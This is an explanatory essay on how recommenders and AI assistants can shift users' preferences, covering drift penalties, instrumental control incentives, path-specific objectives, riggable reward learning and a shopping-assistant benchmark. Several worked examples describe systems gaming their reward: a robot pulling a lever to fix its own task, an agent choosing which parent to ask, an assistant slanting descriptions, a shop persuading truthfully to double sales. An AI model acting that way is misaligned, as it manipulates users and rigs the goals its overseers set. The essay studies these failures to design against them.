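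In the experiment, tastes and items are directions on a circle. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the user's taste, 0 if it is at a right angle and −1 if it points the opposite way. Suppose Ruth starts at 130° and would move to 80° under random recommendations:

| Ruth's current taste and the item she picks | By current taste | By initial taste | By taste under random recommendations | Total |
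|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 270° | 1.00 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |
| Both at 130° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 2.64 |

A recommender that maximises engagement alone has no reason to prefer either row. The penalised one strongly prefers the second.

### An experiment with invented users

The researchers could not directly observe real people's preferences to check such estimates, so they simulated users whose preferences they knew. They generated 10,000 records of ten steps each. All the users started with tastes near 130°, and their choices were more predictable when their tastes were near 80° and especially near 270°. Offered one item that matches their tastes perfectly and one at a right angle to them, a user at 80° picks the match 73% of the time, while a user at 270° picks it 98% of the time. A recommender can therefore get more engagement from users at 270°.

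The users' tastes changed according to a rule adapted from economics, in which people drift towards preferences they expect they can satisfy. Users based this expectation on their current feed and gave extra weight to its most common items, so a feed full of one kind of content pulled them towards it. Under random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement moved them to 270°. A recommender that considered only the next step had a similar but weaker effect.

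The researchers then trained both kinds of recommender with the penalty. These are the average scores over 1,000 runs. (The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
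| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender earned the most engagement, but its users gained nothing from what they picked, judged by their initial tastes. The penalty raised the score by initial tastes from −0.08 to 6.21 and reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The penalised recommenders' higher total is weak evidence by itself because they were trained to maximise it, so the separate scores are more informative.

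As a side effect, users of the penalised long-term recommender also picked items that suited their initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). The objective encourages this because its penalty for items that suit the new tastes better becomes a reward when items suit the old tastes better. If Ruth's tastes have changed, the recommender can raise its score by recommending items that suit her old ones.

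### Training without access to the true users

So far, the recommenders had trained on the invented users themselves, and the researchers had scored them using the users' true preferences. A real company would have only the forecasting network. The researchers therefore trained the long-term recommenders again on users simulated by the network, and compared the network's predicted totals with the true ones:

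| Long-term recommender | Predicted total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| With penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The network ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the one without a penalty. It predicted a score of 1.48, judged by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations, when the true score was −1.83. A company that rejected only recommenders with a negative predicted score would have approved it. The forecasts are therefore more trustworthy for comparing two recommenders than for deciding whether one is acceptable.

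The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because much of the network's training data came from conditions close to the baseline it had to predict. Half of the training records came from a recommender that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, as the random recommender does. A platform that has always personalised its feed might have very little data of this kind.

### From choices to preferences

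The choice rule matters because if Ruth picks one video over another 73% of the time, she may like it much better and choose carelessly, or like it slightly better and choose carefully. Under the rule in the experiment, a 0.25-point gap can produce the same 73% as a 1-point gap if Ruth is four times as sensitive to differences. Carroll and colleagues argue that inferring changing preferences is close to impossible unless designers assume some such rule. Designers of earlier simulations had assumed even more, specifying exactly how users' preferences change.

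When the researchers gave the network a moderately wrong choice rule, its estimates stayed close to those of an ideal reasoner who knew how the users worked. A worse rule made both its estimates and its predictions of users' choices worse. A company can check the predictions against its records, but this check can miss wrong estimates, because two different accounts of someone's preferences can predict exactly the same choices.

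In this method, a preference is whatever drives a choice at that moment. The method does not separate basic preferences from derived ones, so it records a shift when Ruth stops watching kidney videos after her friend's good news. The researchers acknowledge that real people's preferences depend on beliefs about the world, and that capturing this might take much more, and more varied, data. They also concede that they built the experiment so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting its users' preferences, which may not be true of every real service.

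Later work offers some support for forecasting what real people will choose. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, studied how new users of YouTube Music pick artists they like when they sign up. They trained simulated users on records from an existing sign-up procedure, then predicted the effects of a new one in part of the market:

| Source of the estimate | Users | Change in artists picked | Change in artists shown |
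|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 simulated | +1.4% | −1.0% |
| Trial before launch | 134,000 real | −0.8% | −1.3% |
| Records after launch | 500,000 real | +1.2% | −0.8% |

The simulation came closer to the eventual result than the trial did, although the trial's margin of error was wide enough to include both. Hsu and colleagues expect such forecasts to work when the training records are varied and the new system is not radically different from the old ones. A recommender that has found a new way to shift people's tastes may well be too different from the old ones. Their study also covers only choices made in a single sign-up session, so it does not test forecasts of changing preferences.

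### Random recommendations as a stand-in for no system

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender's users with people who could take in all the available content and decide for themselves how their tastes develop. No such people exist, but recommending content at random at least removes the recommender's own selection.

Random recommendations do not remove the influence of the catalogue. In the experiment, the content covered every taste equally. But if a third of the videos on a real site were celebrity gossip, a third of the random recommendations would be too, and the method would treat any resulting taste for gossip as natural.

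*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a large experiment with real users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with random posts, while 6 million others kept theirs. Over a month, the users given random posts spent 35% less time on the platform, and those most affected reported moving to other apps. The simulated users could not leave, because they had to pick something from every list.

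The random feed reduced the number of hateful posts people saw by 27% on average. But the users who had previously seen the fewest such posts saw about 13 in the month instead of 10, so the random feed was not a neutral baseline for them. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. Kalra concludes that users' behaviour mostly reflects tastes they already had. However, everyone in the experiment had used the personalised feed before, so it could already have shaped those tastes.

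In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions but switching it off did not, which suggests that such effects can last. Removing a recommender today can therefore have a different effect from never having had one. The backward step in the 2022 method is meant to deal with this, but it can go back only as far as the platform's records.

Other baselines have their own biases. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes experiments that compared personalised recommendations with best-selling products or the most popular podcasts. If popular items were the baseline, a drift towards majority taste would count as natural. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lets the baseline depend on the context and proposes a limit on how far preferences may move from it, at each step and in total.

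Friends' influence on each other also complicates the choice of baseline. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare their simulated users with a "social-only" baseline, in which nobody clicks on recommendations and people influence only each other. In one of their simulations, 100 users all start with an opinion of −1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the platform keeps recommending content at 1. By their equations, users who click every time settle at about 0.11. One user who never clicks moves to about −0.78 because her friends have moved. If nobody had clicked, everyone would have stayed at −1. A baseline that changes only what this one user sees would count her whole shift as natural, although the recommender caused it through her friends.

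### Why the penalty also falls on welcome change

Suppose Ruth watches a recommended film about owls, then a few more, and discovers that she loves birdwatching. A bird video is now worth 1 point to her. It was worth nothing by her initial preferences, and it would be worth nothing by the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations, because in a catalogue of millions she would probably never have found the owls. A cooking video is worth half a point by all three sets of preferences. If the recommender weights all three equally, the bird video scores 1 and the cooking video 1.5, so it shows her the cooking video although she would enjoy the bird video twice as much.

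The penalty depends on how far a user's preferences have moved from the safe shifts, not on why they moved or whether she is glad they did. Both safe shifts can therefore produce the wrong penalty. Using her initial preferences as the safe shift penalises every change, while using random recommendations exempts only changes that would probably have happened by chance.

Carroll and colleagues accept this. They describe their list of safe shifts as cautious and incomplete, and write that "we don't know what good shifts are". A large departure from the list is a reason to investigate a recommender, but does not necessarily mean that it is harmful. They also do not want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static, so they combine several scores instead of relying on initial preferences alone.

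This reply works better for checking a recommender than for training one. When a company checks a recommender before release, someone can look at a suspicious shift and find that users have taken up birdwatching. Nobody does this during training, so the recommender learns to avoid whatever the penalty discourages, including showing people owls. Designers could add more safe shifts to the list, but then they would have to decide which changes are acceptable, and the method was meant to spare them that decision.

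### Later attempts to measure or limit drift

Zhu, Qin and colleagues built a test for comparing recommenders in *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022). Before any recommendations, simulated users score every item separately, which establishes their initial favourites. The test then measures what share of their later clicks goes to those favourites and how far their preferences shift. Across four simulations, two of them based on real data, recommenders that got more clicks generally got a smaller share of them from initial favourites.

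Some of this came from the layout of the list and required no change in taste. One type of recommender learned to place an item beside a similar but worse one, which made people more likely to choose the better item. Zhu and colleagues also found that recommenders became more manipulative when their training data came from a more manipulative system. This is a problem for any method that learns from a platform's old records. Because the test uses initial preferences as its baseline, it would also count Ruth's birdwatching as a sign of manipulation.

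A penalty can also have no effect on recommendations if the designers overlook that preferences change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful content, although users who reject its recommendations may find some elsewhere. If preferences are fixed, the platform can reduce harm only by keeping people clicking on its own items. Chee and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to show whatever is most likely to get a click, however heavily the designers penalise harm.

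When each choice pulls a user's taste towards the item she chose, an item that is very likely to get a click today may make her more interested in harmful content tomorrow. In tests that combined real film ratings with simulated changes in taste, recommenders that accounted for such changes did up to 77% better than the alternatives. Designers must specify which content is harmful, but the method does not penalise a change of taste as such, so Ruth could take up birdwatching without affecting the recommender's score.

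Measuring drift in real users is harder. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses Amazon's book data to study whether it has become harder for customers to change their preferences. The study measures lock-in, which the 2022 penalty could make worse. But outsiders see only a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's recommender uses.

A lasting change in users' behaviour may not mean that their preferences have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. Much of the lasting change was in what the recommender showed people, so someone who looked only at the clicks might overestimate how much the campaign had changed their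 tastes.

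## Learning rules that cannot gain by changing what they learn

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty lowers a recommender's score when its users' tastes shift too far. Other designs change the objective so that the recommender gains nothing by shifting those tastes. Their designers don't have to decide which tastes are good, but they must estimate what a user would have clicked on without the system's influence and decide what should happen when she changes her mind for good reasons.

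### Posts, opinions and clicks

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a recommender's situation as a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. One arrow runs straight from the posts to the user's clicks, because some posts are more appealing than others. There is also the longer path that Kasirzadeh and Evans traced:

posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

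The recommender, which is rewarded for clicks, has an "instrumental control incentive" over the user's opinions if changing them is a means of getting clicks. To test this, Everitt and colleagues keep the posts the same but give the user the opinions that different posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the incentive exists. They prove that, for a single decision, such an incentive is possible only over variables on a path of arrows from the decision to the reward in the diagram. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot show how strong one is.

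The proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts the clicks from the user's original opinions. Posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, criticise this design, and a commenter on their post gives an example of how it is meant to work. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as she declines one. She accepts a cat post half the time. She accepts a first panda post only 40% of the time, but after reading it she likes pandas so much that she accepts all the others. These are the average numbers of clicks:

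| Subject of all five posts | Real clicks | Clicks predicted from her original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender rewarded for real clicks shows the user panda posts. One rewarded for predicted clicks shows cat posts instead, because it gives every panda post a 40% chance of being clicked, no matter how many the user has already read.

### Old records contain old influence

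The design works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. Companies usually fit such models to past clicks, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that the recommender may then still adapt to how its posts influence people.

Suppose the site had already offered the panda series to 100 people. Forty would have accepted the first post and then the other four, which makes 200 clicks from 260 offers. A model that ignored the order of the posts would estimate a 77% chance of a click on any panda post. That is higher than the 50% for cats, so the recommender would show pandas after all. The diagram would look the same as before because it does not show where the model came from.

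Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it alone. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the design, proposed learning from users who had each seen only one post. The commenter replies that this would leave far less training data and might make the recommendations much worse. A service also has too few clicks from any one person to know her original opinions well. It can pool the clicks of similar users, but that makes it hard to separate what people thought before a post from what they thought afterwards.

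### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea to long series of decisions. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to score correctly and easy to manipulate. A user's political beliefs are one example. The system then counts only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part:

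1. The designers choose a default way of acting that they trust.
2. They estimate how the user's preferences would develop under that default.
3. For each action it considers, the system calculates the reward as though her preferences had developed in the default way.
4. It takes the action with the highest calculated reward.

In the main example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for the short way, but a person is blocking the short way, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary robot pushes them in. Under the path-specific objective, the robot calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot's next calculation starts from the new situation, and it takes the short way.

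The same rule would protect Bob, who rates conspiracy videos at −100 points each until watching the first one converts him. The simplest default treats his present preferences as fixed, so showing him ten videos is worth −1,000 points and leaving him alone is worth 100. If a friend converts him instead, the ten videos are then worth 1,000 points, and the system shows them.

Farquhar and colleagues stress that this differs from trying to keep preferences constant. If Ruth discovers birdwatching through a neighbour, a recommender that starts from her present tastes will show her bird videos, whereas the 2022 penalty would continue to mark them down. But the recommender would never show her an owl film in order to give her a new interest, because it ignores any reward that comes from changing her preferences.

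### The robot that chooses its own task

These recommenders start with a model of what the user wants. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that are still learning their reward function while they act on it. They define a learning process as a rule that takes a complete history of actions and observations and gives a probability to each candidate reward function *R*. The value of a policy, meaning a plan for what to do in every situation, is

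value = Σ *P*(history | policy) × Σ *P*(*R* | history) × *R*(history)

The first sum runs over the possible histories and the second over the candidates. In words, the system scores everything it has done using its final beliefs about the reward function.

Suppose Ruth buys a household robot whose task is either cooking or washing. Cooking the two pizzas in the next room is worth 1 point if the task is cooking. Washing a muddy patch in the room opposite is worth 0.5 points if the task is washing. The robot loses 0.05 points for each move. A lever two squares away sets the task to cooking, and another lever nearby sets it to washing. Until the robot reaches a lever, it gives each task a probability of 50%.

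| Plan | Moves | Score if the task is cooking | Score if the task is washing | Score the robot expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook, then wash | 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cook, then go to the cooking lever | 4 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The robot chooses the last plan, although both of the others score higher whichever task is right. Going to the lever gets no cooking or cleaning done and only makes the robot certain that cooking was its task all along.

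Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the system's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. This robot's final probability for cooking is 50% if it avoids the levers and 100% if it goes to the cooking lever. In a process that is not riggable, the choice of policy does not change the average. When Ruth's assistant was 60% sure that her interest in medical videos would last, asking her had a 38% chance of lowering that figure to 16% and a 62% chance of raising it to 87%. Weighted by their chances, the two results still average 60%.

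A system with an unriggable learning process provably never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse than another available policy under every candidate reward function. Any riggable process can lead to such a choice, either with its current candidate reward functions or after a suitable relabelling of them.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether a system plays chess as white or black, and the system earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that it earns the point by losing, which is much easier. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the average is unchanged.

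They therefore define a stricter standard. A process is "uninfluenceable" if its conclusions depend only on facts that the system can discover but not alter:

*P*(*R* | history) = Σ *P*(*R* | world) × *P*(world | history)

Suppose the levers are gone, and Ruth has already decided on the robot's task and is standing where the cooking lever was. The robot can now learn her decision but cannot affect it. Asking her and then doing the right job is worth 0.50 points on average, because the walk takes four moves. Doing both jobs without asking is worth 0.60, so the robot does both.

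### Asking the wrong parent

Armstrong and colleagues tested these definitions in a small simulated world. An agent asks its parents whether it should be a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. It loses 0.1 points with each step. The standard agent accepts the first answer it hears. The other agent aims for the career its mother would name if asked, and the researchers treated her answer as correct when scoring both agents.

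| What the agent knows in advance | What the standard agent does | Its true score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing about either answer | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent wastes steps hearing an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids a conversation that would commit it to the less rewarding career. The third process is unriggable because the agent cannot push the average answer towards banking, but it is still influenceable because the agent can pick the more convenient person to ask.

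The other agent is an instance of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If a system's goal is whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can read the goal but not change it. If its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If its goal is whatever the envelope *would have* contained in an hour had nobody switched the system on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. Designers can convert any learning process in the same way by fixing a default policy and making the target whatever the process would have concluded if the system had followed that policy. Farquhar and colleagues show that this remedy and the fixed model of a user's opinions are both special cases of path-specific objectives.

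### Influence that nobody rewards

Jiang and colleagues' simulations had already shown that a system can change its users even when it has no incentive to. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that several well-known recommendation methods assume that users' preferences never change, although users do change in response to what they see.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where showing people a topic makes them more interested in it. They treated users' interests as delicate but left the system free to win users' loyalty through good recommendations. Interests still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training and with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it repeatedly showed people the same favourite topics.

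The objective is therefore safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they also describe a user whom a recommender could radicalise simply by showing her the content she already finds most interesting. The field experiment in which X's algorithm moved users' positions on current issues gives some reason to doubt that political opinions are stable enough.

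### Estimating a user who never existed

These objectives require an estimate of how someone would respond to a post if her preferences had developed differently. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) distinguishes counterfactual questions, such as how far a user could have changed her recommendations by behaving differently, from questions about correlations and the effects of an intervention. Counterfactual questions are the hardest to answer from data because nobody can observe the same person living through both histories. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot determine the quantity their system should maximise. Designers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions.

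Armstrong and Gorman show how an estimate can fit all the data and still bring the incentive back. A mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. She loses, overrates the mace and buys one. The designers try to remove the gain from misleading her by predicting purchases from her original ranking of the weapons, in which a cheaper sword is just as good. But watching the opponent also teaches her how to fight with a mace:

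| Opponent's weapon | What she learns to use | Her ranking afterwards | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Sword and mace equal | The cheaper sword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | The expensive mace |
| Mace | Mace | Sword and mace equal | Never observed |

The design needs the last row, but her skill and her ranking always change together, so the records fit equally well whether she buys the mace because she overrates it or because she has learned to use it. If the model attributes her purchases to skill, it predicts an expensive purchase even with her original ranking, and the game keeps matching new players with mace-carriers.

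One of the researchers behind the original design agreed in reply that removing the incentive does not protect people's opinions from side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, because the system can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the ranking. More varied records would help, such as those of players who had practised with a mace without ever losing to one. But the players who fit the missing row may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on her.

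### When the user learns something

A fixed target becomes outdated when the user learns something. If the model of Ruth's "original opinions" dates from the week before her friend's test results, it will predict that she wants kidney videos long after the good news. The feed gains nothing by changing her preferences, but it also doesn't adjust when she changes them herself.

Updating the target before each decision solves this problem, but the new target includes every change in Ruth's tastes, even those the feed caused by accident. If each week's recommendations strengthened her taste for alarming videos by 2%, that taste would be 2.8 times as strong after a year, even though the feed gained nothing from any weekly change.

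Ruth could instead correct the target whenever she likes. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the system's behaviour affects what they tell it. Suppose an assistant can earn 10 points if Ruth wants a holiday that is easy to arrange and 1 point if she wants a difficult one. If it describes the options neutrally, she is equally likely to choose either, and it earns 5.5 points on average. If a slanted description makes her choose the easy one 90% of the time, it earns 9.1 on average, so it gains by slanting the description.

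One reply is that the assistant should aim for what Ruth would want after receiving fair information. It would then take account of her friend's test results, but not of a slanted description. Under the envelope remedy, the designers would write a default policy that informs her fairly, and the assistant would aim for whatever she would say after a conversation that followed that policy. The assistant would gain nothing by slanting the real conversation, because its target depends only on the hypothetical one.

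However, someone still has to decide what counts as fair, because a target that the system cannot influence can still be a bad one. Any fixed default policy makes the target uninfluenceable, even one that starts with ten hours of conspiracy videos. So does a rule to find out what Ruth wants and do the opposite.

Fairness is easiest to specify for derived preferences such as Ruth's interest in kidney videos, since few people would object to a default policy that includes her friend's test results. It is harder to specify for her love of birdwatching, which began with watching owls, an experience more than a piece of information. The system recommends cooking videos if the default policy leaves her alone, as a recommender with the 2022 penalty would, and bird videos if the policy includes a film about owls. It cannot manipulate either target, so requiring an uninfluenceable target gives no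 reason to prefer one policy to the other. Philosophers' full-information accounts of what is good for a person raise a similar question about which experiences to include.

The reply also assumes that there is already a fact about what Ruth would say. Sometimes there may be none, because people often form a preference while answering a question about it. If two equally fair conversations would lead her to different answers, the designers choose between those answers when they choose the conversation. If the assistant has to hold the conversation to find out her answer, its wording can influence her again, unless the designers fix the wording in advance or someone else informs her.

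Armstrong and colleagues accept that uninfluenceable processes require designers to decide a lot in advance, including even what counts as "asking". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but that people can still modify while the system is running. Such a compromise would let Ruth correct her assistant, but would also give it some opportunity to steer her corrections.

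## A shopping assistant whose user does not yet know what she wants

An assistant that aims for what its user would want if she were fairly informed has to decide what to tell her. A single fact can change what she wants to buy without changing what she values for its own sake. She may also have no preference about a feature until someone shows her examples or explains why it matters.

### How one review reverses a choice

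Suppose Ruth needs a raincoat, and staying dry is worth 10 points to her. Coat A costs 3 points, and she thinks it is 90% likely to be waterproof. Coat B costs 5 points and is certainly waterproof. She then reads a review by someone whose coat A leaked, and lowers her estimate to 40%.

| | Value of coat A | Value of coat B | Ruth prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 | 10 − 5 = 5 | A |
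| After the review | 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 | 10 − 5 = 5 | B |

Ruth's basic preference for staying dry is worth 10 points in both rows. Only her derived preference between the coats changes, and it reverses once her probability falls below 80%.

Looking for reviews helps her on average. Suppose she would find a review like this 4% of the time if the coat were waterproof and 54% of the time if it leaked. Her chance of finding one is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 9%, and after reading it she would switch from a coat worth 1 point to one worth 5. The expected gain from searching is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 points. An assistant that hid the review to avoid changing her preference would leave her with a coat that probably leaks.

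Whether a preference seems to have changed also depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Lang and van der Torre (2008), in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, imagine a diner who wants sushi until he learns that the fish is old. If a record lists only "eats the sushi" and "leaves the sushi", his preference seems to have reversed. If it also includes whether the fish is fresh, his ranking is the same before and after.

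Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in an article also titled *Preference Change*, argue that discovering something new can change a person's basic preferences. They imagine a woman who prefers fish to soup and has never heard of turmeric. She tastes a delicious soup, learns that it contains turmeric, and from then on prefers soup with turmeric to fish. They count this as a change in her basic preferences because she could not have ranked meals containing a spice she did not know existed. One could reply that she always liked the flavour and has only learned where to find it. Either way, the calculation for the coats would not have helped her beforehand, because her list of possible meals did not include the one she now likes best.

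### Features that a user has to learn about

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that most tests of shopping assistants assume an expert user, who can say what she wants as soon as the assistant asks. They draw on the view, from 1990s research, that people often construct their preferences while choosing. Someone buying her first hiking boots may know her size and budget but not that tread depth affects where she can walk safely, so asking her how deep a tread she wants doesn't help the assistant.

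Their model of such a user, CoPref, borrows three kinds of product feature from economics:

| Kind of feature | Example | What the user needs before she can form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question |
| Experience | The look of a collar | Examples to react to |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

The simulated user has a target item whose features are her full preferences. At the start, she is aware of only a few of them. After each message from the assistant, she becomes aware of any others that the message addressed in a suitable way. If fabric is a credence feature for her, explaining the fabrics makes her aware of her preference, but asking her about fabric does not.

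To check the model against real people, the researchers asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater. For each one, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for help at least once, and 44% gave all three kinds of response. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that drew the same kind of response from everyone, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference and did not test whether people would have answered a repeated question without help, so the percentages may overstate the effect of the help.

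### The CoShop benchmark

Saracay and colleagues then used CoPref to build CoShop, a benchmark that covers clothes, films and books. It has 100 simulated users for each. Every user stands for a real customer, and her target is the last item that the customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five. A typical clothes shopper starts out aware of about 4 of her 37 preferences. Each test has four stages:

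1. The assistant talks with the user for up to five turns. It can search the catalogue, ask up to 20 questions and show her up to 10 items.
2. It searches the catalogue more thoroughly on its own.
3. It writes a report that recommends five items.
4. The user picks one of the five, judging only by the preferences she has become aware of.

The assistant and the user succeed together if she picks the target. They fail if the assistant leaves it out or if she can't tell it apart from the other four options.

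The researchers tested five models under three conditions. These are the results for clothes:

| Model | Success when told every preference | Success when the user can answer any question | Success when the user has to learn | Share of her preferences the learning user ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% | 36% |
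| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% | 48% |

All five models could find a garment once they knew what the user wanted, but did much worse when the user first had to learn her own preferences. The best scores with learning users were 46% for films and 20% for books, both from GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models. Technical failures make the conditions harder to compare in these two catalogues. For example, GPT-4.1 mini scored only 17% on films when told everything the user wanted, because it often never stopped searching. Newer models have replaced these five, so the scores are better evidence of what makes the task hard than of what assistants can do today.

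The main problem was that users learned little. The researchers had given every model a summary of the three kinds of features, but no model volunteered explanations, so users learned nothing about their credence features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already said. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, it asked separately whether the user was "still set on" no pocket, no hood and no lining. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns.

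Users who had learned little about their own preferences were also poor judges of the final report. GPT-5.2 included the right garment in 65% of its reports, but users picked it only 56% of the time. The researchers reran the final choice, first with complete item descriptions and then with users also aware of all their preferences. For every model except gpt-oss-120b, preferences that users didn't know they had explained most of the gap between what the assistant found and what the user chose. Better-informed users would also have made the assistant's search easier.

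The researchers tried a crude remedy, replacing the assistant's descriptions of its example items with complete catalogue entries. Averaged over the three catalogues, GPT-4.1 mini's users ended up with 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. But the simulated user takes in everything she reads, while a real shopper might give up on a sweater whose description covered dozens of features.

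Some of the benchmark's other assumptions are also doubtful. It infers each feature's kind from the customer's past purchases, which makes waterproofing an experience feature for all 100 clothes shoppers. But Ruth knows she wants to stay dry without looking at examples. More importantly, the user's target never changes. She forms the preference that matches it whatever an assistant says about a fabric, so a slanted explanation works as well as a fair one. CoShop can therefore measure whether an assistant helps a user find out what she wants, but not whether it talks her into something else.

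Other tests point to the same difficulty. *AcCoRD* (2026) describes simulated shoppers and travellers with "triggered" preferences, which they form only when the assistant mentions a relevant fact. A runner might not know that some shoes contain carbon-fibre plates until she sees a pair. These preferences, along with wishes that no available product could meet, were the hardest for all five models tested. Prompting the models to reason about their uncertainty did not help.

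Training may work better than prompting. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with a simulated user whose wishes form a tree, from broad ("a poem with an animal") to specific ("a tabby cat"). She can recognise a specific wish only after she has recognised the broader one above it. The assistant earns a point for each wish she discovers and loses up to a point for a long reply. In writing tasks with 75 people, users were more satisfied with the trained assistant and spent less time using it.

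The simulated user can discover only wishes that are already in her tree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over them. If developers gave an assistant a point for each new wish a real user formed, it would earn points by giving her wishes, whether or not they made her better off.

### Truthful advice that doubles sales

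CoShop's assistants had no stake in what the user bought. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask what someone who does have a stake in another person's decision can achieve by choosing which information to provide. In their example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction decides which investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge. The example also applies to a shop, with the same numbers.

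Suppose 30 of a shop's 100 items suit Ruth. She buys an item only if she is at least 50% sure that it suits her, so without advice she buys nothing. If the shop's assistant told her exactly which items suit her, she would buy 30. Instead, it recommends all the suitable items and three in seven of the others:

| | Items that suit Ruth | Items that don't | Chance that an item suits her |
|---|---|---|---|
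| Recommended | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Not recommended | 0 | 40 | 0% |

Ruth buys all 60 recommended items. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, but the shop could break the tie by recommending one fewer unsuitable item.) She knows how the assistant chooses, and her beliefs are correct throughout. They average 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, which is where she started. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule requires only that this average stay the same. The shop can produce any pattern of beliefs with that average by choosing what to reveal, and it picks the pattern that sells the most.

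Armstrong and colleagues' test for a riggable learning process also checks only an average. Ruth's beliefs would pass a similar test, even though the assistant has doubled the shop's sales compared with what they would be under full information.

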